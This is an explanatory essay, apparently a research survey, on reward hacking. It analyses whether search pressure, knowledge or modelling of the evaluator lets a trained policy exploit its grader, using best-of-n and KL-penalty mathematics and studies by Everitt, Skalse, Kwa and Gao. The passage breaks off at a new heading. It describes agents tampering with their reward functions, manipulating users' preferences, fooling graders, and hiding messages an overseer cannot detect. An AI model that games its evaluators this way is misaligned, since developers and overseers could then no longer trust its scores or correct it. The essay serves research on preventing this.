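# Which Abilities of an Agent Drive Evaluator Exploitation: Search Pressure, Knowledge, or Modelling the Evaluator

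## The argument that a more capable agent outwits a model of its judge

Evaluator exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, occurs when a machine-learning system earns high scores through its evaluator's mistakes while the quality people wanted stays flat or falls. Developers train and choose AI systems largely by score. A person, a test suite or another model rates the outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Nobody can write what people actually want as a formula, so these raters stand in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces padded answers, flattery, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with evaluators to the gap between the stand-in and the real objective.

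A common explanation for evaluator exploitation is that the agent becomes more capable than its evaluator and outwits it. That may be right, but "capable" covers at least three abilities: trying many candidates, knowing things, and predicting what the evaluator will accept. An agent can be strong in one and weak in the others, and a defence against one may not work against another.

### Taking the influenced person out of the loop

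In practice, an agent can influence the person who gives its reward. *REALab* (2020), a simulation framework for studying such problems, uses the running example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback, such as answers to a question about how satisfied they are. The assistant's actions affect the user and therefore the feedback they give later. The user may come to approve of something they would have rejected before the assistant influenced them. The assistant therefore has an incentive to change the user's preferences, although the designer wanted it to conform to their current ones.

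Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define this incentive precisely. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. In their toy example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and other tiles let the agent set it directly. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to those tiles, sets the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects everything.

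Two of the remedies in that work replace the influenced user with an estimate of the uninfluenced one. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the user's real preferences as a hidden quantity and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions that Everitt and colleagues list, such as that the feedback must not itself change the world, the agent's only reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. With a *counterfactual reward function*, the agent optimises the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless course of action. On the grid, that course is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent doesn't have to follow it. It predicts that the user would then have set the reward to diamonds, and collects diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the real user, because its actions don't affect what the user would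 have chosen in the hypothetical case. A cruder version of the same idea is to collect judgements from people who have never met the agent, fit a model to those judgements, and use the model to assign the reward.

All of these depend on an estimate of what somebody would say. Direct learning needs a rule that connects preferences to feedback, and the designer has to supply it, because the intended reward is never visible in the data. The counterfactual version needs a learned account of how the user comes to give the feedback they give. Either can be wrong, and this opens the way to an objection:

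1. The model of human judgement is imperfect. For some outputs it predicts approval that people would not give.
2. The agent becomes more capable than the model.
3. The agent's greater capability is what lets it find those outputs.
4. So the exploit has only moved. The agent used to gain by working on the person, and now it gains by working on the model of the person.

Premise 1 is hardly controversial. Everitt and colleagues accept it. Their designs remove the incentive to tamper with the scoring process, but they say that specifying a good reward function remains an open problem. The objection concerns this remaining problem, where an agent leaves the scoring process alone and finds inputs that the process misjudges, so it does not refute their result. Premise 2 is a forecast that may not hold, since developers can improve the evaluator too.

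Premise 3 is in question, though it sounds almost like a tautology and the literature often treats it as background. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work forever, because a sufficiently capable agent "may find ways around most defenses". In a footnote they suggest that growing capability might include better planning and better prediction of counterfactuals in unfamiliar environments. Yet in the same work they decline to assume that an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that competence often precedes comprehension. The agent in the footnote works out where the weakness is, whereas an agent with competence but no comprehension reaches it without working that out. Wang and colleagues combine these two kinds of agent when they explain why reward hacking worsens as models get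 smarter. One of their three causes is the search pressure that "powerful policies" exert. But search pressure can be heavy when a weak model is sampled ten thousand times and absent when a brilliant one is sampled once.

The conclusion could still be true if premise 3 is false, since an agent might only need enough tries to find the model's errors. But the usual practical lesson, that people are safe as long as the evaluator stays more capable than the agent, would no longer hold. Whether modelled or uninfluenced judges are worth having would also depend on which ability lets the agent find the errors.

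### An essay grader that overrates length

Suppose a company wants a language model that writes good school essays. It collects a few thousand essays with teachers' marks and fits a grading model to them. The better essays in that sample tended to be longer, so the grading model learned to treat length as a sign of quality. It gives each essay the mark a careful teacher would, plus one point for every 200 words beyond 500.

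The *policy* is the model that writes the essays and that the company optimises. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score, which here is the grading model but elsewhere may be a person or a test suite. A *judge* is an evaluator that is a language model prompted to grade answers. The *proxy reward* is the grader's mark, which the company optimises. The *gold reward* is a better measure of what the company wanted, such as the average mark from a panel of careful teachers, and the company keeps it out of the optimisation so that optimisation doesn't distort it. Evaluator exploitation is a high proxy reward that comes from the grader's errors, while the gold reward stays flat or falls.

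One of the two common ways to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The company draws n essays and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose n is 2. The first essay has 500 words and deserves a 7, which is the score the grader gives it. The second deserves a 5, but the grader gives it an 8 because it is longer, at 1,100 words, so the company keeps the worse essay.

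*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. The company samples essays, scores them, adjusts the policy so that the high scorers become likelier, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty. In the standard recipe for learning from human preferences, which Wang and colleagues write out, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

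where $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward for output $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the *KL divergence*, the average over the new policy's outputs of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the new policy writes only essays of a kind that the old one wrote one time in a hundred, and is otherwise unchanged, it has moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

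### Three ways to the same long essay

*Search pressure* is how many candidates someone tries and how strongly they favour the high scorers. Suppose the starting policy writes an 1,100-word essay one time in fifty. A single draw has a 2% chance of being that long, but a batch of 64 has about a 73% chance of containing at least one such essay, and a three-point bonus for length will often make it the top scorer. The policy is the same in both cases and has no information about the grader, so the difference comes from drawing more essays and selecting the highest scorer.

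Knowledge can let a policy exploit the grader on its first attempt. If the policy's training data included forum posts in which pupils complain that this grader rewards padding, the policy may pad its first essay to 1,100 words. This is *exploit knowledge*, meaning knowledge of a particular loophole or of the scoring procedure. *Domain knowledge* is what the policy knows about the task itself, here history or literature. A policy that knows more about the French Revolution can write a better essay, but it can also pad a mediocre one with six hundred words of accurate but irrelevant fact.

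*Evaluator modelling* means predicting what the evaluator will accept and using that prediction to choose an output. A policy that has never read about this grader and gets only one attempt might reason that a company probably fitted the grader to teachers' marks, that longer essays probably got higher marks in that sample, and that a longer essay will therefore probably score higher. It could then exploit the loophole without having been told about it or having found it by trial and error.

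The three cases look alike from the outside because each produces a long, dull essay with a high mark, but changing the grader would distinguish them. If the company switches to a grader that overrates quotations, the policy with a memorised tip about length keeps padding its essays. Search adapts only after a new round of sampling and scoring. The policy that models its evaluator could adapt immediately if it has some information about how the new grader was made.

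The abilities also contribute to one another, so they are harder to separate in practice than by definition. After enough reinforcement learning, a habit that search discovered is stored in the policy's weights and works like exploit knowledge. Modelling an evaluator also requires some knowledge. The distinction still holds at the moment of discovery, when some process first finds an essay that the grader misjudges.

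### A smarter overseer can still fail

The worry about agents and the models that score them goes back to work on *informed oversight*. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor used this name around 2016 for the problem of judging an agent's output without knowing what the agent knew when it produced it. Their version of the worry is more careful than the three-premise argument and undercuts it in one respect, because it does not require the agent to be more capable than its judge.

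Arbital's wiki entry *Informed oversight* states the argument formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y), hoping to make A do its best by B's own standard U(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) *relative to A*, which roughly means that A cannot predict where B's estimate will be wrong. B's greater intelligence does not guarantee this, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that B never had.

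In one example, B wants partial Sudoku solutions that extend to a complete one. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of the solution. B can find complete solutions of its own, but most of them do not match A's fragment, so B cannot tell whether the fragment is sound. This requires a puzzle far too large to check exhaustively, unlike a newspaper Sudoku. In another example, B wants cat pictures with no hidden messages but cannot detect a well-hidden one. It has to give every cat picture the same score, so it either rewards the bad ones or fails to reward the good ones. The clearest example uses a one-way function, which anyone can compute forwards but nobody can feasibly run backwards. A can easily produce a string by feeding the function an input that begins with 111, but B, however clever, cannot tell from the string whether it was produced that way.

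In each case the weaker party wins because it knows how it made the thing. Likewise, a plagiarist knows which book the essay was copied from, and a far better-read grader may not. Premise 2 is therefore not necessary for the conclusion, because an agent can be less capable than the evaluator overall and still know the one relevant fact that the evaluator doesn't.

A commenter on the Arbital entry distinguishes between the Sudoku and cat picture examples. In the Sudoku case, A can justify its answer by revealing the full solution, and B need only reward it for doing so. In the cat picture case, there is no short proof that a picture is clean. It may be possible to prove that a picture is dirty, but someone has to get that proof from the party it incriminates. The essay grader falls somewhere between the two, since anyone who reads the essay can see the padding if they look for it.

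The entry also considers letting B see A's thought process. That would help when the agent has reasoned its way to the exploit or has information about its output that it did not disclose, but much less when the exploit came from selection. The policy that produced one long essay in 64 was not reasoning about the grader, so an overseer checking its reasoning for signs of an attack would find an ordinary attempt at an essay.

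### Four things to measure

"More exploitation" is as vague as "more capable". Exploits can start sooner, happen more often, fool the evaluator more completely, or become more elaborate, and any of these changes can occur without the others.

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), a study of policies trained against language-model judges, gives a workable definition of *onset*, or how soon exploitation starts. Every ten training steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice. The experimenters compute what share of the 200 answers are wrong by the gold standard, belong to a given family of exploits, and still get past the judge. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which that share is at least 0.05 above its value before training. Subtracting the pre-training value matters because a judge can mistakenly pass wrong answers from an untrained policy that hasn't yet exploited it.

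*Frequency* is the share of all outputs that exploit the grader, and *depth* is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. If the policy writes 200 essays, 50 of them poor, and the grader passes 40 of the poor ones, the frequency is 20% and the depth is 80%. If 100 of the 200 essays are later poor and the grader passes 80 of those, the frequency doubles to 40% and the depth stays at 80%.

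*Sophistication* is how many steps and how much planning an exploit takes. Padding an essay takes one step, while faking a source takes several, because the agent has to invent the source, cite it in a plausible format and build the argument so that the grader has no reason to check it.

Different abilities may drive different measures of exploitation. Exploit knowledge should make onset earlier, since the policy does not have to wait for a lucky sample. More search pressure should raise frequency once the policy has found a trick that is rewarded. Depth may depend more on the evaluator than on the agent, because if a grader catches a certain kind of bad essay every time, no amount of sampling will get that kind through. Evaluator modelling is most likely to matter for sophistication. If an exploit needs three independent steps, each of which the policy would take by chance one time in a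 hundred, it will turn up about once in a million samples, and blind search will rarely find it unless the partial steps are also rewarded. All of this is conjecture until someone runs the experiment, but it means that a result about one measure cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes one ability and holds the others fixed. To test search pressure, the experimenter can keep the same policy and evaluator and raise n, the number of samples. To test exploit knowledge, the experimenter can keep n fixed and give one copy of the policy a description of the loophole. Evaluator modelling is harder to isolate, because most prompts that get a policy to think about its grader also tell it something about the grader. All three tests need a gold reward, since a rising proxy reward on its own could mean that the policy's outputs are getting better.

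Comparing a small policy with a large one under the same grader does not meet this standard. The larger model knows more, is probably better at predicting graders, and starts from a different spread of outputs, so a search with the same n covers a different pool. If it exploits the grader more, any of these three differences could be the reason. Varying the evaluator has a similar problem, because a larger judge usually makes fewer errors and also changes the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between policy and evaluator (the gap narrows if the policy is ahead and widens if the judge is). In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Haosen Wang (2026) addresses this second problem by measuring separately how fast and how far a policy fools its judge. Wang reports that twelve pairings of policy and judge were too few to formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's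 own ability to tell right answers from wrong.

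## How search finds an exploit without understanding the evaluator

Some early examples of evaluator exploitation seem to involve little more than search pressure, which requires less of an agent than knowledge or evaluator modelling does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions two. In 2002, researchers reported on an electronic circuit they had bred by artificial evolution, which makes random changes and keeps the high scorers. The circuit was supposed to contain its own oscillator, a component that produces a regular signal, but it picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead. In 2017, OpenAI reported on a robot that was learning from human preferences to grasp an object. It moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as success.

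Neither a circuit nor a procedure that makes random changes to it has beliefs about how the circuit is tested. The robot is a less clear example because its policy did learn, but a policy can learn to repeat a rewarded position without understanding why it was rewarded.

### How many draws an exploit takes

Suppose each output of the starting policy is an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ draws miss the exploit with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of finding it at least once is

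$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each output has a small probability $p$ of containing the exploit, a search needs about $n = 0.69/p$ draws for a 50% chance of finding it. That is about 693,000 draws for an exploit that turns up once in a million outputs, and 69 for one that turns up once in a hundred. An exploit that turns up half the time takes a single draw.

The formula has no term for how well the policy understands its evaluator. Knowledge and evaluator modelling can still substitute for search by raising $p$. If a tip about the essay grader's weakness for length raises the share of padded essays from one in a million to one in a hundred, the search needs 10,000 times fewer samples on average. A policy that infers the weakness for itself gets the same reduction.

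Partial knowledge can also help search find an exploit, even if no single piece of it amounts to understanding the exploit. Blind search needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding the earlier three-step exploit, where each step has a probability of one in a hundred. If the policy knows one of the steps and always takes it, search needs about 6,900 draws, and if it knows two, 69.

### Finding an exploit and keeping it

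Best-of-n returns only the highest scorer, so an exploit also has to beat everything else in the batch. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets up an example small enough to calculate exactly. The policy has five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
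| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Output c is the best one. Outputs d and e are the evaluator's mistakes, and the worse mistake is also the rarer one. The chance that best-of-n returns a given output is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than it, minus the chance that they all score lower. Applying this to Wahi's figures gives:

| n | Chance of returning e | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
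|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The first few draws help because they mostly replace a and b with c. Gold reward peaks at eight draws. After that, larger batches keep turning up d and then e, and by 512 draws the result is worse than a single random output. The proxy reward rises throughout. The policy and the evaluator are the same in every row.

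Researchers often describe this kind of selection by how far it moves the output distribution, using the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence. Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

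where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected output. At 64 draws the bound is 3.2 nats. At 693,000 draws, enough for an even chance at the one-in-a-million exploit, it is still only 12.4 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of $n$.

The true divergence can be much smaller than the bound. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a policy has two equally likely outputs and the evaluator prefers one. Selection can at most return the preferred output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases. In Wahi's example the ceiling is log 200, or 5.3 nats, because the top-scoring output started with a probability of one in 200. The bound is close to exact only when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in a batch, which is normal for long texts and moderate $n$.

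### What reinforcement learning would do with unlimited search

The penalised objective that Wang and colleagues write out for reinforcement learning has an exact solution. If the optimiser could search every possible output, it would arrive at the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each output's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. This is called *tilting* the starting policy. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses it to compare two outputs. The ratio of their new probabilities is the ratio of their old ones times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in proxy reward. If the two started out equally likely, the new ratio depends only on the proxy reward, whatever their real quality.

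Suppose an exploit scores one point more than everything else, and everything else scores the same. Its share of the tilted policy's outputs is then

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation:

| β | Share if p was one in a million | Share if p was one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 60% |
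| 0.1 | 2.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The exploit's share of outputs rises abruptly as $\beta$ falls because $\beta$ sits in an exponent. For the rarer exploit, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises its share from about one output in fifty to nearly all of them. A developer who tested at 0.1 and saw little wrong would have had almost no warning of the jump.

Knowledge substitutes for optimisation here too, but at a very different rate. The common exploit reaches half of all outputs at a $\beta$ of about 0.22, and the rare one at about 0.07. A threefold reduction in the penalty therefore offsets a 10,000-fold difference in starting probability. If training worked this way, the policy's knowledge would hardly matter, because slightly stronger optimisation would make up for a large lack of it.

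### Training cannot reward what it never samples

The tilted policy is where a perfect optimiser would end up, but actual reinforcement learning learns only from outputs that the policy happens to produce. A run that draws 64 samples at each of 200 steps produces 12,800 samples. If the policy didn't change during the run, an exploit with a probability of one in a hundred would be expected to appear 128 times. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would be expected to appear 0.013 times, so about 99 runs in 100 would never come across it. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the formula puts 99.8% of the ideal policy's outputs on the rarer exploit, yet the actual run would almost certainly produce a policy that never uses it.

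Wahi makes the same distinction between what a method can represent and what a particular optimiser discovers. A language model gives positive probability to nearly every string of text, so every exploit is formally available from the start, but this is little evidence that any particular exploit will ever be sampled.

The number of sightings depends on the size of the run. A run with ten million samples should produce the one-in-a-million exploit about ten times, so a small run without exploits is weak evidence about a large one. The number also depends on how $p$ changes during training. If the evaluator gives a little reward for the first step of the three-step exploit, the policy produces that step about 128 times in the small run, and the step becomes common. The remaining two steps then have a probability of one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for all three. If the second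 step also earns reward, the same thing happens again, and search can reach an exploit that it was very unlikely to find in a single sample, without any understanding of the evaluator. Training can also move the policy away from an exploit if the honest outputs it reinforces look nothing like it. Even when the exploit does appear, one sighting may not be enough for the policy to learn it, because a single sample changes the policy only slightly and another may not appear for a long time.

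The discovery limit therefore protects best against exploits that are rare and earn no reward until they are complete. A policy's knowledge matters a great deal for these exploits, contrary to what the tilting formula suggests, because it determines whether training has any examples of the exploit to reinforce.

### The size of the evaluator's errors

So far the exploit has been one output with a fixed bonus, but a real evaluator makes errors of every size, and extensive search selects outputs with the largest ones. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size, as with the bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

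*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero, but a gold reward no better than at the start. One such policy gives a small probability, $c/t$, to outputs that score above a very high threshold $t$, which raises the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more.

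When the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, the same gain in average score requires less KL divergence if the policy targets higher scores. Suppose a fraction $t^{-3}$ of the starting policy's outputs score above $t$. Giving 1% of the probability to outputs that score above 1,000 raises the average by at least about 10 and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving 0.001% to outputs that score above 1,000,000 raises it by at least as much and requires only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where a fraction $e^{-t}$ score above $t$, each of these moves would require about 10 nats, so targeting higher scores would not reduce the divergence.

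A different penalty can help in some of these cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the weight given to the most extreme scores. This rules out unbounded gains in proxy reward when a heavy tail still falls faster than any power of $t$. The $t^{-3}$ tail above falls too slowly for that guarantee.

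The theorem of Kwa and colleagues describes which policies the penalty would allow, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the example, outputs above 1,000 start with a probability of one in a billion, so the discovery limit fully applies. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that training probably doesn't end at a policy with near-zero KL divergence.

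They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were less clear for one of the two models. They then searched for adversarial inputs. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is small for a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy. This is decent evidence that neither model has catastrophically heavy tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

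### Bad outputs with erratic scores

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed *and independent of the gold reward*, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit. But in experiments, gold reward has repeatedly fallen under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the independence assumption is false, and they give a small example of how this can undo the gains. Gold reward follows a bell curve centred on zero. The evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but adds random noise to the scores of mediocre ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection favours higher and higher scores, the average gold reward goes back to zero, because almost all of the extreme scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive noise.

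Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, turn this into a formula for problems with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all on bell curves. Best-of-n is a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few draws the means decide it, and with many draws the spreads do. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

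$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose right answers score two points higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 draws if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, but at about seven draws if it is 2. The evaluator's average preference for right answers is the same in both cases, so the two evaluators would get the same rating on a test that checks only averages.

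The formula is an approximation, so accuracy can peak at a somewhat different point. But the condition behind it seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used several well-regarded reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how much search it takes to reach a fault of this kind. If the fault affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, it can change the average quality of the selected output by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the full range of the gold reward. That factor is the formula for finding a single exploit, with $\delta$ in place of $p$. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can therefore change average quality by at most about 3% of the range in a batch of 32, but by up to about 99%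 in a batch of 5,000. An evaluator's average accuracy barely reflects such a fault, because nearly all the answers being averaged fall outside the affected scores.

Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. All six were on a programming task. With one model, correctness peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, it fell from the second draw onwards. The remaining 59 combinations showed no such fault, but as Gui and colleagues point out, a pool of 32 answers cannot reveal a fault that takes thousands of draws to reach.

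### Exploitable in principle, and how far away

Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to design a proxy that leaves search nothing to exploit. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

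But the second proxy is safe only as long as the robot can't act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans just the attic with one that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth. The proxy scores the first robot higher, by 1 to 0.9, while the owner would score the second higher, by 1.8 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the finite environments they study, when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't change this general result. For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

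This result is discouraging for language models, because they sample their outputs at random, but "hackable" means only that a bad trade exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies an optimiser will visit, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot that would do more good by solving climate change. The theorem implies that $p$ is almost never exactly zero, but whether anybody runs into the exploit depends on how large $p$ is, and it could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

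Keeping a policy close to where it started does not reliably prevent exploitation, because an exploit can lie nearby. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, none of which has any real value. The proxy wrongly gives the second one a point. A policy that moves to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% is 0.28 nats from the start, yet it exploits the proxy less than the starting policy did because it produces the overrated output less often. A policy that moves to about 33%, 40% and 27% exploits the proxy more, although it is only 0.013 nats from the start, about a twentieth of the distance.

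Distance from the starting policy still limits the damage. When the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the gap between proxy and gold reward can grow by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For the nearby policy, this allows an increase of 0.08, and the actual increase is 0.07. But the bound doesn't rank policies by how much damage they do, and it doesn't protect against an error that is already common at the start. In a second version of Wahi's five-output example, the evaluator overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. Drawing two outputs instead of one cuts the average gold reward from 0.31 to 0.18, with a KL divergence of less than 0.2 nats.

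### The objection to searching against a grader at all

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and others think that this problem comes from a design mistake. An agent built to find whatever a grader rates highly has a reason to look for the grader's errors, so the grader would have to be right about every output the agent could come up with, and no grader will be. On this view, the remedy is to stop building agents with that aim rather than to improve the grader. Similarly, a pupil who wants to understand the French Revolution, rather than to get a good mark, has no use for a trick that fools the marker, even one that would work.

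Skalse and colleagues make a partly similar recommendation. They suggest using a learned reward to help train a policy in a controlled setting, with separate checks before deployment, and they list imitation learning among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

Search can find an exploit even when the agent isn't the one searching. A developer who trains a well-meaning agent by sampling essays, scoring them and reinforcing the high scorers is selecting for the grader's errors, whatever the agent cares about. If the policy pads one essay in fifty and the grader overrates padding, training will reinforce it even though the policy was never aiming at a high mark. Best-of-n sampling is a clearer example, since anyone can apply it to a sincere policy and get a system that picks out whatever the grader overrates.

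This reply seems right for common exploits and much weaker for rare ones. If an exploit appears in one in a hundred attempts, a modest training run samples it over a hundred times and can reinforce it without any help from the agent. If it appears in one in a million, the run most likely never samples it unless something raises its probability, as an agent looking for the grader's mistakes would. Turner's proposal would therefore remove one of the things that make rare exploits reachable. It would do little about an essay grader that gives higher scores to long essays when the policy already writes plenty of them.

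## What changes when optimisation or policy size grows and the evaluator stays fixed

If agents exploit their evaluators by being more capable than them, a large policy should exploit a given evaluator more than a small one does. Two studies tested this and seem to disagree. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a language model overoptimised about as much as one with a fifth as many parameters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that larger agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, but later work still builds on their experimental designs.

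### A reward model in place of human raters

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. The policies were GPT-3 language models that answered written instructions.

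Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge" out of ten samples, and a muddled description of a tornado out of 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues say their design doesn't capture the difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

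Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the average gold reward, with the starting policy's average set to zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

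The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and are fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, gold reward would peak at $d = 2$ (4 nats, or about 150 draws) and return to zero at $d = 4$ (16 nats, or about 24 million draws). The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. It probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

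Gao and colleagues chose these functional forms because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data from up to 1,000 draws, also predicted gold reward well at up to 60,000 draws.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of search pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

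### A penalty that worked like stopping early

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a stronger penalty, training settled closer to the starting policy, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run earlier would therefore have given the same gold reward. The penalised policies earned more proxy reward at the same distance, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider.

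This suggests that the penalty limited how far the search went without steering it away from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues trust this finding less than their others because it may depend on the training settings. Gao, posting on a forum as leogao, said that the effect had not appeared under some other settings but had also appeared in other environments.

### Making the evaluator larger

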